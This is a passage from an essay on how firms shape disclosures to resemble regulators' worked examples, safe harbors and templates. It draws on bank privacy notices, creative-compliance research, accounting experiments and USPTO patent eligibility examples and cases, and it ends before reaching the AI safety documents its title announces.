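# How Firms Write Disclosures to Match Regulators' Worked Examples, from Patents and Tax to AI Safety Documents

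## What worked examples, safe harbors and templates do

Regulators often require written descriptions from firms, such as how a bank shares its customers' data, how a company manages its risks or what an invention consists of. They publish specimen texts, forms and sets of facts with rulings to show what is acceptable. Regulators want firms to learn from these, and most of that learning is harmless, but sometimes a firm learns only how to produce a document that looks right. Writing to the template means shaping a document or an arrangement to resemble a published example or form, regardless of the underlying facts. Lawyers and accountants have long been familiar with versions of this practice in tax, patents and securities, and it may also occur in the safety documents that AI developers now publish.

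A hypothetical case shows how a template can hide differences between firms. A regulator of chemical warehouses tells operators to describe how they handle safety incidents. It publishes a sample paragraph saying that incident reports go to a safety officer outside the operations department, who reviews each one and can stop work. Two firms file that paragraph, changing only the company name. At the first, the officer has two staff, reads every report and stopped work twice last year. The second gave the title to a finance manager and set up a mailbox that nobody opens. The regulator's examiner sees only the filings, which are identical, and so has no reason to treat the firms differently.

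A disclosure's substance is the facts or practices it exists to report, as distinct from its wording. The reviewer is the examiner, court, agency or auditor that decides whether to accept a filing or, for some voluntary disclosures, the index that scores it. In the warehouse case, the disclosures have the same wording but different substance, and the reviewer has only the wording.

### Legal force

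How much a firm gains by matching its disclosure to a worked example, safe harbor or template depends on the legal force of each. A worked example is a set of facts or a specimen text that an authority publishes with its verdict, to show how a rule applies. A firm whose case looks similar gains an argument but no immunity. A safe harbor is a rule under which anyone who meets stated conditions counts as complying, or escapes liability. A template is a form or list of headings that regulators or readers expect a disclosure to follow. A firm may have to fill it in, and may gain nothing from doing so beyond having filed.

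The same sample wording can have different legal effects at different agencies. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires US financial institutions to send customers a notice about how they share personal information. Eight federal agencies wrote parallel rules to implement this requirement and attached sample clauses that institutions could use. Seven of the agencies gave notices based on those clauses a safe harbor, while the Securities and Exchange Commission treated the clauses as guidance, according to the Federal Register's *Final Model Privacy Form Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (2009). That rule ended the clauses' status as a safe harbor or guidance and replaced them with a two-page model form. The form is both a template and a safe harbor. A bank may write its own notice, but one that uses the form satisfies the disclosure requirements for notices, as the Federal Reserve (2009) announced.

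AI developers publish two newer kinds of disclosure. A model card describes an AI model's uses, tests, limits and risks; laboratories call the longer versions system cards. A model card's headings mostly follow custom, so it is closer to a template than to a safe harbor. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. Developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, and some laws now require them.

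The oldest reason for regulators to publish examples, even though firms can copy them, is to provide certainty. Thomas Babington Macaulay, who chaired the commission that drafted the Indian Penal Code of 1837, wanted to leave nothing to judicial interpretation. The Week's *Learning from Macaulay* (2019) gives this as the reason the code has so many illustrations. The Spectator reported in July 1838 that they were nearly as long as the laws themselves.

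Regulators also issue templates so that readers can compare disclosures. The original bank privacy rule prescribed no format or standard wording, so institutions wrote their own notices. The agencies found these hard to compare, even when two institutions had identical practices. Some banks put the notice deep in long terms and conditions. Others opened with assurances about how much they valued privacy, which drew attention away from the information sharing that the notice was supposed to disclose. Letting institutions choose their own wording did not prevent evasive notices. In 2006 Congress told the agencies to develop a form that would let consumers compare institutions.

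Most industry commenters objected to parts of the proposed form, largely because they thought it too simple to describe complicated sharing policies accurately. They had an interest in saying so, but the worry is fair, because a form covers only what its designers thought of. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (Xian, Tran and colleagues, 2025) points out that banks now run websites and mobile apps whose data sharing calls for further privacy notices. The standardized notice is therefore no longer the only privacy document a customer has to read.

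### Rules, standards and creative compliance

The remaining reason is cost, which depends partly on whether the law uses a rule or a standard. "Do not exceed 55 miles an hour" is a rule; "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while adjudicators decide what a standard requires afterwards, when they judge what somebody did. Rules therefore tend to cost more to create, and standards tend to cost more to use because each person and each adjudicator has to work out what they mean. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act in line with a rule when they can cheaply find out how it applies to them. He treats the level of detail as a separate question from timing, since a rule can be crude or elaborate.

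A worked example sits between a rule and a standard. It fixes the answer in advance for one set of facts and leaves everything else to the standard. This saves the regulator work, because it has to decide only one case rather than a whole class of them. Firms then know the answer for that case but not for others, so a firm that dislikes uncertainty has good reason to move toward the example. It can do so by changing what it does or, usually more easily, by changing what it writes.

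Kaplow's argument is about people who want to know what the law requires of them, but the sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet has spent decades interviewing people who want to know how to stay within its words while escaping its effect. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet 2001) distinguishes four responses to a legal demand. People may comply willingly, comply with bad grace, or not comply. Those with money and good lawyers may also practice creative compliance, which means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

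McBarnet's clearest example, from research with Christopher Whelan, is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' losses and debts in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. So A's advisers split B's shares into two equal classes, with A taking the ordinary shares and its bank taking the preference shares. A and the bank each appointed half of the directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. A therefore controlled every decision B made without meeting either criterion, and could place risky borrowing in B without showing it to shareholders.

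The advisers could do this because the definition was precise. It set two numerical or near-numerical conditions, so they knew exactly what to avoid. McBarnet accordingly describes detailed rules as potential "recipes for avoidance". Firms can similarly follow a published example to get approval.

Precise rules do not necessarily cause the behavior. McBarnet also stresses that creative compliance requires someone who sees law as material to work on. One banking lawyer interviewed in 2004, before the banking crisis, said that where law is inconvenient to the economics of a deal, "the lawyer must get round it". McBarnet (2010), in *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?*, argues that banks would have looked for a way round any regulation, however formulated. Such interviews are good evidence of the interviewees' motives but rather weak evidence of how common those motives are. The wording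 of rules and the attitude of those subject to them can both matter, since precise wording makes circumvention easier for those who already want it.

A more awkward objection is that talk of letter and spirit implies that firm and regulator both know what the spirit is. Picciotto notes in *Constructing Compliance* that even sociolegal scholars tend to assume basic agreement on the core meaning of a rule, with doubt only at the edges. If that assumption fails, a firm that the regulator thinks is gaming the rule may sincerely believe it has complied. This is a real possibility wherever a regulator has published an example without explaining which of its features mattered. It does not apply to the orphan subsidiary, whose voting arrangements make no sense except as a way around the definition.

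### Would the text change if the facts changed?

A firm is writing to the template, and not just doing something similar, if it would have drafted and filed the same text even had the practice it reports been weaker or absent. If the safety officer at the first warehouse operator checks the draft and would have struck out anything untrue, that operator's text would have changed with the facts. The second operator would have filed the same text regardless, because nobody there consulted the facts.

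Honest standardization passes this test because some part of the document still changes when the practice does. The bank privacy form centers on a table of the types of sharing that federal law contemplates. For each type, the bank indicates whether it shares in that way and whether the customer can limit it. Thousands of banks can use the same rows and headings, but a bank that starts sharing data with its affiliates still has to change an answer. The privacy rule separately requires the notice to reflect the institution's actual practices. Identical wording by itself is therefore not evidence of anything.

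Boilerplate is standard wording that many firms use and reveals little about any one of them. It fails the test, often without anyone intending to mislead. A sentence such as "we maintain processes designed to identify significant risks" is true of nearly every company and would stay true even if the processes got much worse.

Matching a worked example is different from lying, although a firm can do both at once. A firm lies when it makes a statement it knows to be false. The second warehouse operator did lie, since its officer reviews nothing. If it had written "receives each report" instead of "reviews each report", the statement would have been true, because the mailbox does receive them, but a reviewer still couldn't tell from it whether anyone acts on an incident. The agencies that studied bank notices found a similar problem with the sentence "We do not sell your information to third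 parties", which some institutions used in contexts that raised concerns about misrepresentation. A bank can truthfully write that sentence while giving data away or sharing it under a joint arrangement. A firm can also lie without using a template, for example by inventing an accident rate.

A firm can copy the regulator's example word for word and still describe its own practice accurately. Whether it wrote to the template depends on how it came to file the text. If someone compared the example with the firm's practice, found that it fitted, and would have amended it otherwise, the firm copied only for convenience. If the firm would have filed the paragraph regardless, it wrote to the template and the paragraph was true by luck. A reviewer cannot distinguish these cases from the text alone and needs other evidence, such as earlier drafts or, better still, the filing from a year in which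 the practice changed. If a paragraph about the safety team stays the same while the team shrinks from three people to none, the firm is writing to the template.

The hard case becomes harder if the firm reads the example, realizes that it has no such officer and appoints one, which makes the paragraph true. If the officer does the work, the example has succeeded, because it taught the firm what to do. But the orphan subsidiary also rested on true statements. Company A owned no more than half of the equity, and its lawyers would have had to revise their opinion if the shares had been split 51 to 49. The arrangement therefore passes the test on ownership but fails it on control, which the accounts existed to reveal, because they would have looked the same whether A's control was loose or total. The test has to be applied to the substance rather than to whichever facts the rule mentions. Picciotto's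 objection also applies here, because people who disagree about the purpose of a disclosure will disagree about whether it passes.

Goodhart's law is closely related, but it describes what happens to a measure rather than what one firm does. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), a paper about audit in British universities.

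The collapse can happen without gaming. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) start from a proxy that equals the true goal plus random noise. Selecting the highest scores on such a proxy partly selects for lucky noise, so the winners turn out worse than they looked, even if all of them were honest. Writing to the template falls under what Manheim and Garrabrant call the adversarial form, in which an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse.

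If 60 of 100 firms have the practice a regulator cares about, and only those 60 file a paragraph that matches the regulator's example, a match identifies the practice with certainty. Once the other 40 learn to write the paragraph, all 100 filings match, and a reviewer who reads one can infer only a 60% chance that the firm has the practice, the same chance as before reading it. This is a case of Goodhart's law caused by firms writing to the template, and it leaves the 60 honest firms unable to use the paragraph to show that they are different.

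### When the empty match is cheaper

Whether those 40 firms will bother to learn the paragraph depends partly on money. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let s be the cost of the real practice, q the probability that someone discovers it is missing, and L the loss that the firm then suffers. A firm that builds the practice pays s. A firm that files an empty match pays L with probability q, or qL on average. If the reviewer accepts both filings alike and the firm cares only about expected cost, it prefers the empty match when

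qL < s

If s = $10 million, q = 5% and L = $1 million, the expected loss is $50,000, which is 1/200 of the cost of the practice. If the regulator had enough inspectors to catch every firm, q would be 100% and the expected loss would rise to $1 million, but the firm would still save $9 million by going without the practice. To deter the firm, L would have to exceed $10 million if detection were certain, or $200 million if the chance of detection were 5%.

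L can include more than a fine. If the regulator also orders the firm to build the missing practice, L rises to roughly $11 million, which is enough to deter the firm if detection is certain but not if the chance of detection is 5% (an expected loss of $550,000). Other factors lower L. McBarnet observes that a tax scheme can fail in court without anyone branding it a fraud, because its designers at least had a legal argument, and has called this function of creative compliance "fraud insurance". Matching a regulator's own example gives a firm such an argument. A safe harbor can reduce L to zero if its conditions concern only the document, and an empty match is then cheaper than building any practice that costs money. A substance override, which is a rule or doctrine that lets a court or regulator disregard a formal match when the substance is missing, raises L by removing the protection the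 firm was counting on.

The model leaves out firms that want the practice for their own reasons. A warehouse operator that expects its safety officer to prevent a fire may find that the officer saves more money than the position costs, so it has no reason to pretend, whatever the values of q and L. The model also leaves out the possibility that a firm could truthfully state that it has no such officer. Whether a firm does so depends on how the regulator treats firms that admit a gap. If an admission means certain refusal and an empty match carries a 5% risk, the regulator has given firms a reason not to be honest.

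Plenty of copying probably involves no calculation, although the model assumes that someone did one. People in accounting experiments tend to use example-based reasoning, which means they judge a case by its resemblance to an example, even where the two differ in ways that matter.

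## Why people copy examples even when the facts differ

Accounting standards often include worked examples, and accountants have to decide whether a transaction is similar enough to follow one. *Accounting Standards, Implementation Guidance, and Example-Based Reasoning* (Clor-Proell and Nelson, 2007) reports two experiments on how an example changes that decision. Participants judged whether a company could properly recognize an item in its income statement, that is, count it in this year's profit rather than leave it for another year.

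In the first experiment, some MBA students read an affirmative example, in which the accounting treatment was appropriate, and others read a counterexample, in which it was not. The researchers also varied whether the case concerned revenue or an expense. As they had predicted, students were more likely to decide that their case should be treated like the example they had read.

Following the example would not always have raised the company's reported profit for the year. Recognizing revenue immediately raises that profit and recognizing an expense immediately lowers it, so the effect depended on both the type of item and whether the example recognized it immediately.

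| Case | Following an example that allows recognition | Following an example that refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Higher profit this year | Lower profit this year |
| Expense | Lower profit this year | Higher profit this year |

Someone trying to make the company look profitable would have followed the example in two of these combinations and departed from it in the other two. MBA students judging a case in an experiment also gain nothing from the company's profits. Reasoning by resemblance therefore explains the result more easily than strategy does.

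Examples should have some influence, because each one shows how the standard setter decided at least one case. A reader who is unsure how strict a standard is can reasonably take an affirmative example as a sign of leniency. Clor-Proell and Nelson's second experiment makes it harder to justify the whole effect this way. They gave more experienced practitioners an affirmative example, a counterexample or both. Those who received both responded as if they had read only the affirmative example. One might have expected their answers to fall between those of the other two groups, since they had seen a case decided each way.

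People asking whether a case qualifies may look for an accepted example and stop once they find enough in common with their own. Practitioners may also have learned at work to look for a way to say yes. Either way, a regulator that publishes a rejected case beside an accepted one can't assume readers will give the two equal attention.

### How shared facts crowd out differences

In the chemical warehouse regulator's sample paragraph, the safety officer receives incident reports, works outside operations, reviews each report and can stop work. Suppose a third firm's officer does the first three but cannot stop work, and a compliance manager has to judge whether this arrangement is also acceptable.

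The manager starts from the example, because it is the only case with a known answer, and looks for each of its facts at the firm. The manager quickly finds three of the four. This looks like a strong resemblance, so the manager gives the matches too much weight and treats the missing power as a detail. Facts about the firm that the example doesn't mention are even easier to miss. If the officer's bonus depends on keeping the warehouse running, nothing in the example would prompt the manager to think about bonuses.

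In a hypothetical weighting, the power to stop work counts for 70% and the other three facts count for 10% each. The firm's arrangement shares only those three facts with the example, so it matches by 30%. A manager who counts all four facts equally would mistakenly put the match at 75%.

One remedy is to tell readers which facts matter most. Accountants call this fact-weighting guidance, and some accounting standards now include it. In *Example-Based Reasoning and Fact-Weighting Guidance in Accounting Standards*, Capps, Koonce and White (2017) tested its effect on how preparers (the people who produce companies' financial statements) judge a transaction. In their experiment, the guidance reduced preparers' tendency to favor the treatment in the example but did not eliminate it.

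The 2014 conference version of the study, *Fact-Weighting Guidance and the Biasing Effect of Examples in Accounting Standards*, reports that participants focused too much on the facts their transaction shared with the example. They adjusted their judgments in the direction the guidance indicated, but not far enough, and consistently overestimated the likelihood that the transaction qualified for the same treatment. In the warehouse illustration, a manager who moved halfway from equal weights to the correct ones would give the power to stop work 47.5% and each of the other facts 17.5%. The match would fall from 75% to 52.5%, still well above the 30% that the correct weights would give.

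The transaction in the experiment was ambiguous, so the result is weak evidence about cases that differ glaringly from the example. The result most directly supports the claim that readers overweight the facts a case shares with the example. This leaves less weight for the differences, so readers neglect them.

Capps and colleagues also found that preparers were not fully aware of how the guidance affected their judgments. This limits what a regulator can learn by asking a firm why it thought an example applied, because the person who made the judgment may answer honestly but be wrong about the reasons.

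### Structuring transactions around precise rules

Accountants sometimes match a rule on purpose. In *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms to recall clients they believed were trying to manage earnings, meaning to push reported profit in a direction they wanted. The auditors described 515 attempts. Where a standard was precise, managers were more likely to structure a transaction around it, and auditors were less likely to demand a correction of these structured attempts. Where a standard was imprecise, managers tended to make attempts without structuring transactions.

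The auditors' leniency is the more important finding for regulators because it means structuring worked. A manager who had met the exact terms of a precise standard was more likely to keep the accounting treatment, even though the auditor suspected the motive. But the auditors could describe only the attempts they had noticed and remembered. They also decided for themselves which clients were managing earnings, and may have inferred the motive from a transaction's odd structure. This would make structuring look more common among deliberate attempts than it is.

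In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) gave chief financial officers the same transaction but varied the precision of the accounting standard. Under the less precise standard, the officers were less likely to report aggressively and agreed with each other more. The greater agreement counts against the argument that detailed rules produce consistent accounts.

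The task was to classify a lease as capital or operating. A company had to show a capital lease on its balance sheet as an asset and a debt, but not an operating lease. The old American standard treated a lease as capital if it lasted for at least 75% of the asset's useful life, while the international standard did so if it lasted for "the major part" of that life. Standard setters have since replaced both.

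*Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, by Hunter, Rose and colleagues, partially repeated the study with 135 senior finance staff in the United States and Bangladesh. Participants played the controller of a company that was just short of analysts' profit forecast and would reach it by choosing an operating lease. The lease ran for seven years with an option for an eighth, and participants had to decide whether to count the extra year. Some read that managers received much of their pay in stock they could sell at any time, while others read that managers had to hold the stock for at least five years.

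When managers could sell at once, participants reported more aggressively under the 75% rule than under the vaguer wording, as in the original study. The result reversed when managers had to wait to sell. On a scale from 1 (definitely an operating lease) to 10 (definitely a capital lease), the average answer fell from 6.9 to 5.1 under the vaguer wording and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.8 under the 75% rule. Hunter and colleagues suggest that participants with a long horizon wanted to keep liabilities off the balance sheet and felt freer to use the flexibility of the vaguer standard. Precise rules therefore do not always produce more aggressive reporting. A regulator that replaces a number with a principle may get worse results if firms' incentives differ from those in the original experiment.

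Evidence from real companies also points to deliberate structuring. Hunter and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas of companies that had relied heavily on capital leases. After an American standard moved those leases from the footnotes to the balance sheet, the companies reported far fewer of them and correspondingly more operating leases. Hunter and colleagues also describe a 2004 experiment by Psaros and Trotman on whether to include another company in the group accounts, the decision the orphan subsidiary was designed to control. Slightly more participants left the company out under a rules-based standard.

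These studies concern numerical thresholds such as 75% rather than worked examples, so they bear on examples only indirectly. In *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, Nelson counts examples and implementation guidance as rules, along with numerical thresholds. That grouping makes sense here because examples and thresholds both give a firm a definite target. But a firm can measure how far it is from 75%, while it can only argue about how closely it resembles an example. Deliberate matching may therefore be less exact with examples and harder to distinguish from a mistake.

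### From accounting cases to company filings

In the experiments, participants read a written case and chose an accounting treatment. A legal department drafting a disclosure has more time, can consult outside advisers and last year's filing, and has several people read the draft before it goes out.

Some of this should reduce error. A second reader who hasn't studied the example may ask at once whether the officer in the warehouse firm's draft can stop work. Agoglia and colleagues found that a strong audit committee, the part of a board that oversees financial reporting, made chief financial officers less aggressive under the more precise standard but made no difference under the less precise one. Oversight can evidently restrain people tempted to exploit a rule, but the finding doesn't show that it catches honest mistakes about how closely a firm's facts resemble the example.

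Expertise seems to offer limited protection against this tendency. The practitioners in Clor-Proell and Nelson's second experiment still reasoned from examples. Zenker (2018) notes that many professional judges believe that other people regularly misjudge the relevance of evidence but that judges mostly avoid doing so. About five decades of research on biases in judgment undermine that confidence. Lawyers who draft disclosures do a different job, but they are probably susceptible too.

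Company drafting also has hazards that the experiments lacked. The participants had the relevant facts in front of them, whereas a lawyer at headquarters may know the regulator's sample paragraph well and know little about the safety officer's daily work. The lawyer may then leave out a fact because no one reported it, rather than because the lawyer gave it too little weight. Later reviewers may miss the omission because they compare the draft with the example, which they have at hand, and don't visit the warehouse to check it against the actual work.

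Companies can also choose which examples to consult. An adviser who knows twenty published examples can pick the most favorable one and give it to a junior lawyer, who then sincerely concludes that the firm's case resembles it.

The experiments are good evidence that honest, experienced people give too much weight to resemblance, but much weaker evidence of how often that error remains in a large company's final filing. Some differences between the laboratory and a company make the error less likely to remain, and others make it more likely.

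### Innocent and strategic matching

Matching is innocent when the people responsible believe that the facts support it, and strategic when they know that the facts do not or avoid finding out. Both can count as writing to the template. If the safety officer lacks the power to stop work, a manager who overlooks this and one who notices but says nothing both file the same paragraph they would have filed if the officer had that power. The innocent manager would probably change the text if the difference became large enough to notice, for example if the safety officer resigned and the firm did not hire another.

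A regulator can't tell from one filing whether a firm copied an example innocently or strategically. Many filings might reveal more, because the two motives should produce different patterns. Innocent copiers should sometimes follow an example even when it hurts them, as when a company doesn't recognize revenue that it properly could have. Strategic firms should follow examples mainly when it benefits them. If the regulator has published a numerical threshold, they should also cluster just on the favorable side of it. For example, a large group of leases at 74% of an asset's life would be hard to explain as honest mistakes.

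New guidance could also separate innocent firms from strategic ones, but only if the regulator can see what firms actually do. Suppose the warehouse regulator announces that the officer's power to stop work matters most. Some innocent firms will realize their mistake and either give the officer that power or admit that the officer lacks it. Others will keep overrating their resemblance to the example, as some of the preparers did. A strategic firm can add a sentence about stopping work. The regulator would then see similar sentences from a firm that changed its practice and a firm that changed only its wording.

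Self-interest and honest error can be hard to tell apart. Hunter and colleagues describe an experiment by Peytcheva (2018) in which participants classified a picture that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, and earned more if they called it a rabbit. When the picture was relatively clear, it made no difference whether their instructions resembled precise rules or broad principles. When it was more ambiguous, fewer participants answered "rabbit" under the principles. Some of those who answered "rabbit" may have been cheating, and others may have seen a rabbit because they hoped to. A compliance manager whose bonus depends on approval is in much the same position when comparing the firm with a published example.

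Whether a firm copies an example knowingly or by mistake still matters when a regulator decides what to do. A higher penalty can deter a firm that knows its facts don't fit the example. It doesn't directly help a manager who mistakenly believes they fit, although it may persuade the firm to pay someone to check. Better guidance can help the honest manager, but a strategic firm may use it to write a more convincing paragraph.

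## Patents: claims written to match the patent office's examples

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) publishes worked examples that have no legal force. Its examiners follow them anyway, and they are the first to decide whether an application succeeds, so lawyers have good reason to consult the examples when drafting. If someone later challenges the patent, a court applies its own test. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, has repeatedly declined to follow the office's guidance.

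For a limited time, a patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention. Most of the document describes the invention, and the numbered sentences at the end, called claims, define what the owner controls. Someone infringes a claim only by doing everything it lists, so adding conditions usually makes a claim narrower. A claim to a chair with four legs and a cushion does not cover a chair without a cushion.

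An applicant who adds a step to a claim therefore gives up the right to stop anyone who omits that step, whereas the warehouse operator loses nothing by lengthening its paragraph about its safety officer. The substance behind a claim is what the inventor contributed. A match is empty when the claim resembles an acceptable one but the contribution is still something that nobody may patent.

US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, laws of nature or natural phenomena. The Supreme Court has reasoned that these are "the basic tools of scientific and technological work", and that a monopoly on them might hold back more innovation than it encouraged. The rule is hard to apply because every invention relies on some law of nature or abstract idea.

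Courts use the Alice/Mayo test, named after Supreme Court decisions of 2012 (*Mayo*) and 2014 (*Alice*), to separate excluded concepts from patentable applications of them. At step one, a court asks whether the claim is directed to an excluded concept. If it is, the court asks at step two whether the claim's other elements, alone or in combination, turn the concept into a patentable application. A claim to a formula for scoring loan applicants would fail at step one, and adding "on a computer" would not make it patentable at step two. A claim that passes the test must still be new, not obvious and properly described.

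### The office's numbered examples

Examiners apply a longer version of this test, set out in the USPTO's *2024 Guidance Update on Patent Subject Matter Eligibility, Including on Artificial Intelligence*. They first ask whether the claim recites an excluded concept. If it does, they ask whether the claim as a whole integrates the concept into a practical application. A claim that does so is eligible. Otherwise, they ask whether the claim adds "significantly more" than the concept itself. The office treats the first two questions as equivalent to the courts' step one and the third as equivalent to step two.

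The patent office had issued 46 numbered examples by July 2024, when it added three on AI. Each example sets out some facts and one or more claims, then explains whether each claim is eligible for a patent. Example 47 has three claims about artificial neural networks that detect anomalies in data. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, claims 1 and 3 are eligible and claim 2 is not.

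Claim 1 covers a chip, with its artificial neurons, memory and connections, and the office found no abstract idea in it. Claims 2 and 3 cover methods in which a computer trains a neural network with the same two standard algorithms and uses it to find anomalies. Claim 2 ends when the neural network outputs data about the anomalies. A&O Shearman's *USPTO Updates Guidance On Patent Subject Matter Eligibility For AI* explains that this claim fails partly because a person could do several of its steps mentally, such as detecting an anomaly. In Claim 3, the neural network analyzes network traffic, and the computer then traces malicious packets to their source address, drops them and blocks future traffic from that address. Claim 3 still recites an abstract idea, but these last steps put the idea to practical use by making the computer network more secure.

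A lawyer can learn from this pair to end a claim with an action instead of a report. Suppose a company has trained a neural network to spot suspicious card payments. A claim that ends with a list of suspicious payments resembles claim 2. If the lawyer adds that the computer declines each payment and blocks the card, the claim resembles claim 3, although the inventor has contributed nothing new. The addition narrows the claim only slightly, because almost any bank that used the network would want to decline the payments.

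The same guidance lists as an abstract idea a method of checking two financial records against each other and telling a bank not to process the payment if they differ. The Federal Circuit had held that method ineligible in *Bozeman Financial v. Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta* (2020). The card company's claim is structured like the accepted example but covers the same subject as *Bozeman*, so although its lawyer would cite the example to the examiner, a competitor would cite *Bozeman* in court.

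Some examples are safer to follow than others. The USPTO's *Examples* on abstract ideas, written to accompany its 2014 interim guidance, include a claim that the Federal Circuit had upheld in *DDR Holdings v. Hotels.com*. Others are hypothetical claims, some of which the office adapted from real cases by adding an abstract idea "for teaching purposes". An applicant who follows a hypothetical claim relies only on the office's prediction of what a court would do, without the court decision that supports the *DDR* example.

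The patent office calls its examples "illustrative only" and warns that other facts may lead to other outcomes. In 2024 it added that its guidance does not have the force of law and gives nobody a right to enforce against the office. Applicants still value the examples. Dickinson Wright's *Key Takeaways from Claim Examples in the 2024 AI Patent Eligibility Guidance* (2024) calls the update "a lifeline for patent prosecutors", the lawyers who file applications, because it includes sets of eligible and ineligible claims. The firm expects its readers to learn from the contrast. In Clor-Proell and Nelson's experiment, however, accountants who read paired examples responded as if they had seen only the approval.

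### Cleveland Clinic and Example 29

In *Cleveland Clinic Foundation v. True Health Diagnostics LLC* (2019), the Cleveland Clinic asked the Federal Circuit to give weight to one of the patent office's examples. The clinic had discovered that people with coronary artery disease have more of a protein called myeloperoxidase (MPO) in their blood. It first patented a way to assess a person's risk of heart disease by comparing their MPO level with that of healthy people. The Federal Circuit held in 2017 that this patent claimed a law of nature, the correlation between MPO and the disease.

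By then the clinic had two more patents, which claimed methods of detecting raised MPO in patients who already had the disease. It argued that these covered a laboratory technique, not the correlation. It also argued that the trial court should have deferred to the office's guidance and to the examiner, who had allowed the claims in light of Example 29. The office had published that example in May 2016. It describes an invented protein, JUL-1, that occurs only in people with an invented disease, julitis.

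| | Example 29, claim 1 | Claim 1 of one clinic patent |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Detect JUL-1 in a patient | Detect raised MPO in a patient's sample |
| Sample | Plasma from a human patient | Plasma from a human patient with cardiovascular disease |
| Detection | Add an antibody to JUL-1 and detect binding | Add antibodies to MPO and detect binding |
| Comparison | None | MPO level in the general population or apparently healthy people |

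The two claims use nearly the same laboratory procedure, but the clinic's claim is limited to patients with the disease and compares them with other people. Those additions bring in the correlation that the court had already called a law of nature. True Health, the company accused of infringement, argued that the office had approved a way of detecting a protein that did not link the result to any disease. On that view, the clinic relied on the similarities between its claim and the example and gave too little weight to the difference that mattered, as participants in the accounting experiments tended to do.

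The Federal Circuit's more basic objection was that the example was "strikingly similar" to a claim it had held ineligible in *Ariosa v. Sequenom* (2015), which covered a test for fetal DNA in a pregnant woman's blood. The only unconventional element in both was the discovery that something was present in the sample. The court reasoned that if the claim in Example 29 resembled the clinic's claims, *Ariosa* controlled and all of them were ineligible. The court said it greatly respected the office's expertise but was "not bound by its guidance".

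The office had therefore published an approval that conflicted with the court's decision from the year before. An applicant could have matched Example 29 exactly and still ended up with an invalid patent. The court also disregarded the clinic's change of wording, from assessing risk to detecting a protein, and agreed with the trial judge that the distinction was "overly superficial". In effect, the court applied a substance override, a power more familiar from tax law.

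The case establishes that the clinic used the resemblance as a defense, but it is weaker evidence that the clinic wrote its claims to match the example. The court made no finding about how the lawyers drafted the claims, and adding an antibody and detecting whether it binds is an ordinary way to describe this kind of test. Afterwards, the law firm Sterne Kessler told applicants to read the guidance carefully, because even strict adherence to the examples "is not a guarantee of valid patent claims".

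### Approved by the board, rejected by the court

Unlike the nonprecedential ruling in *Cleveland Clinic*, *In re Rudy* (2020) bound later panels of judges. Rudy had applied to patent a method of choosing the color of a fishing hook to suit the clarity of the water and the light. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the patent office, upheld the examiner's rejection. Rudy argued that the board had misapplied the office's guidance or failed to defer to it. The Federal Circuit replied that the guidance was not itself the law and that case law prevailed wherever they differed. It then found the claims ineligible under its own cases, as the board had under the guidance, so the choice of test did not change the outcome.

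*cxLoyalty v. Maritz* (2021) concerned a computer system that let customers spend loyalty points with outside vendors. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board held the original claims ineligible but accepted amended ones. The Federal Circuit held the amended claims ineligible too, because they still carried out an abstract idea on ordinary computer components.

The same thing happened in *Rideshare Displays, Inc. v. Lyft, Inc.* (Fed. Cir. 2025). Rideshare Displays owned patents on a way for passengers to find the right car. The car displays an indicator, such as a code or icon, and the passenger checks that it matches the one on their phone. Lyft challenged the patents, and the Patent Trial and Appeal Board found all the challenged claims unpatentable because earlier inventions anticipated them or made them obvious. Rideshare proposed substitute claims. In one, a signal goes to the driver's phone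 once the car is within a set distance of the passenger, and the system then creates the indicator and displays it on the car and the passenger's phone. The board accepted several of the substitute claims.

The board thought the claims provided "a technological solution rooted in computer and network technologies". This wording closely follows *DDR*, where the Federal Circuit had approved a solution "necessarily rooted in computer technology". The patent office had made *DDR* into one of its first examples, but the board cited the case itself, so it may have taken the phrase from there. The Federal Circuit disagreed and compared the invention to the hand-printed name cards that drivers hold up at airports. The judges reasoned that phones and displays made that practice more convenient without improving how the devices themselves worked. They declined to adopt the office's framework and reversed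 the board.

The board and the court may have been answering different questions. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, Rideshare argued that the Federal Circuit had misread the board's decision. The court believed the board had found an abstract idea at step one and approved the claims at step two. According to Rideshare, the board had approved them under the office's question about practical application, which the office counts as part of step one. The head of the patent office at the time had described the decision the same way in a March 2024 brief to the Federal Circuit defending the claims' eligibility.

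Rideshare lost, but its account fits the structure of the office's test. The mistake, if it was one, may not have changed the result. The court explained why the claims failed at step two by quoting an earlier case about whether claims were "directed to an improvement in computer functionality", which is the kind of question courts ask at step one. Even so, a court can lose an examiner's reasons when it has to restate them under a different test.

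An applicant who rewrites a claim to match the patent office's examples may not add anything that the original application did not describe. The Federal Circuit gave this as another reason to reverse. The judges read Rideshare's application as describing either a system that generates another signal as the driver approaches or a driver who creates another indicator by hand. They found no description of a system that creates a new indicator because the car has come within a set distance. The board had found enough support in the application, and Rideshare complained that the judges had raised this argument themselves at the hearing.

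This written-description rule limits what an applicant can borrow from an example after filing. If the card company's application never mentioned declining payments, its lawyer could not add that step after reading Example 47. But a lawyer who reads the example before filing can put a sentence about declining payments in the original description.

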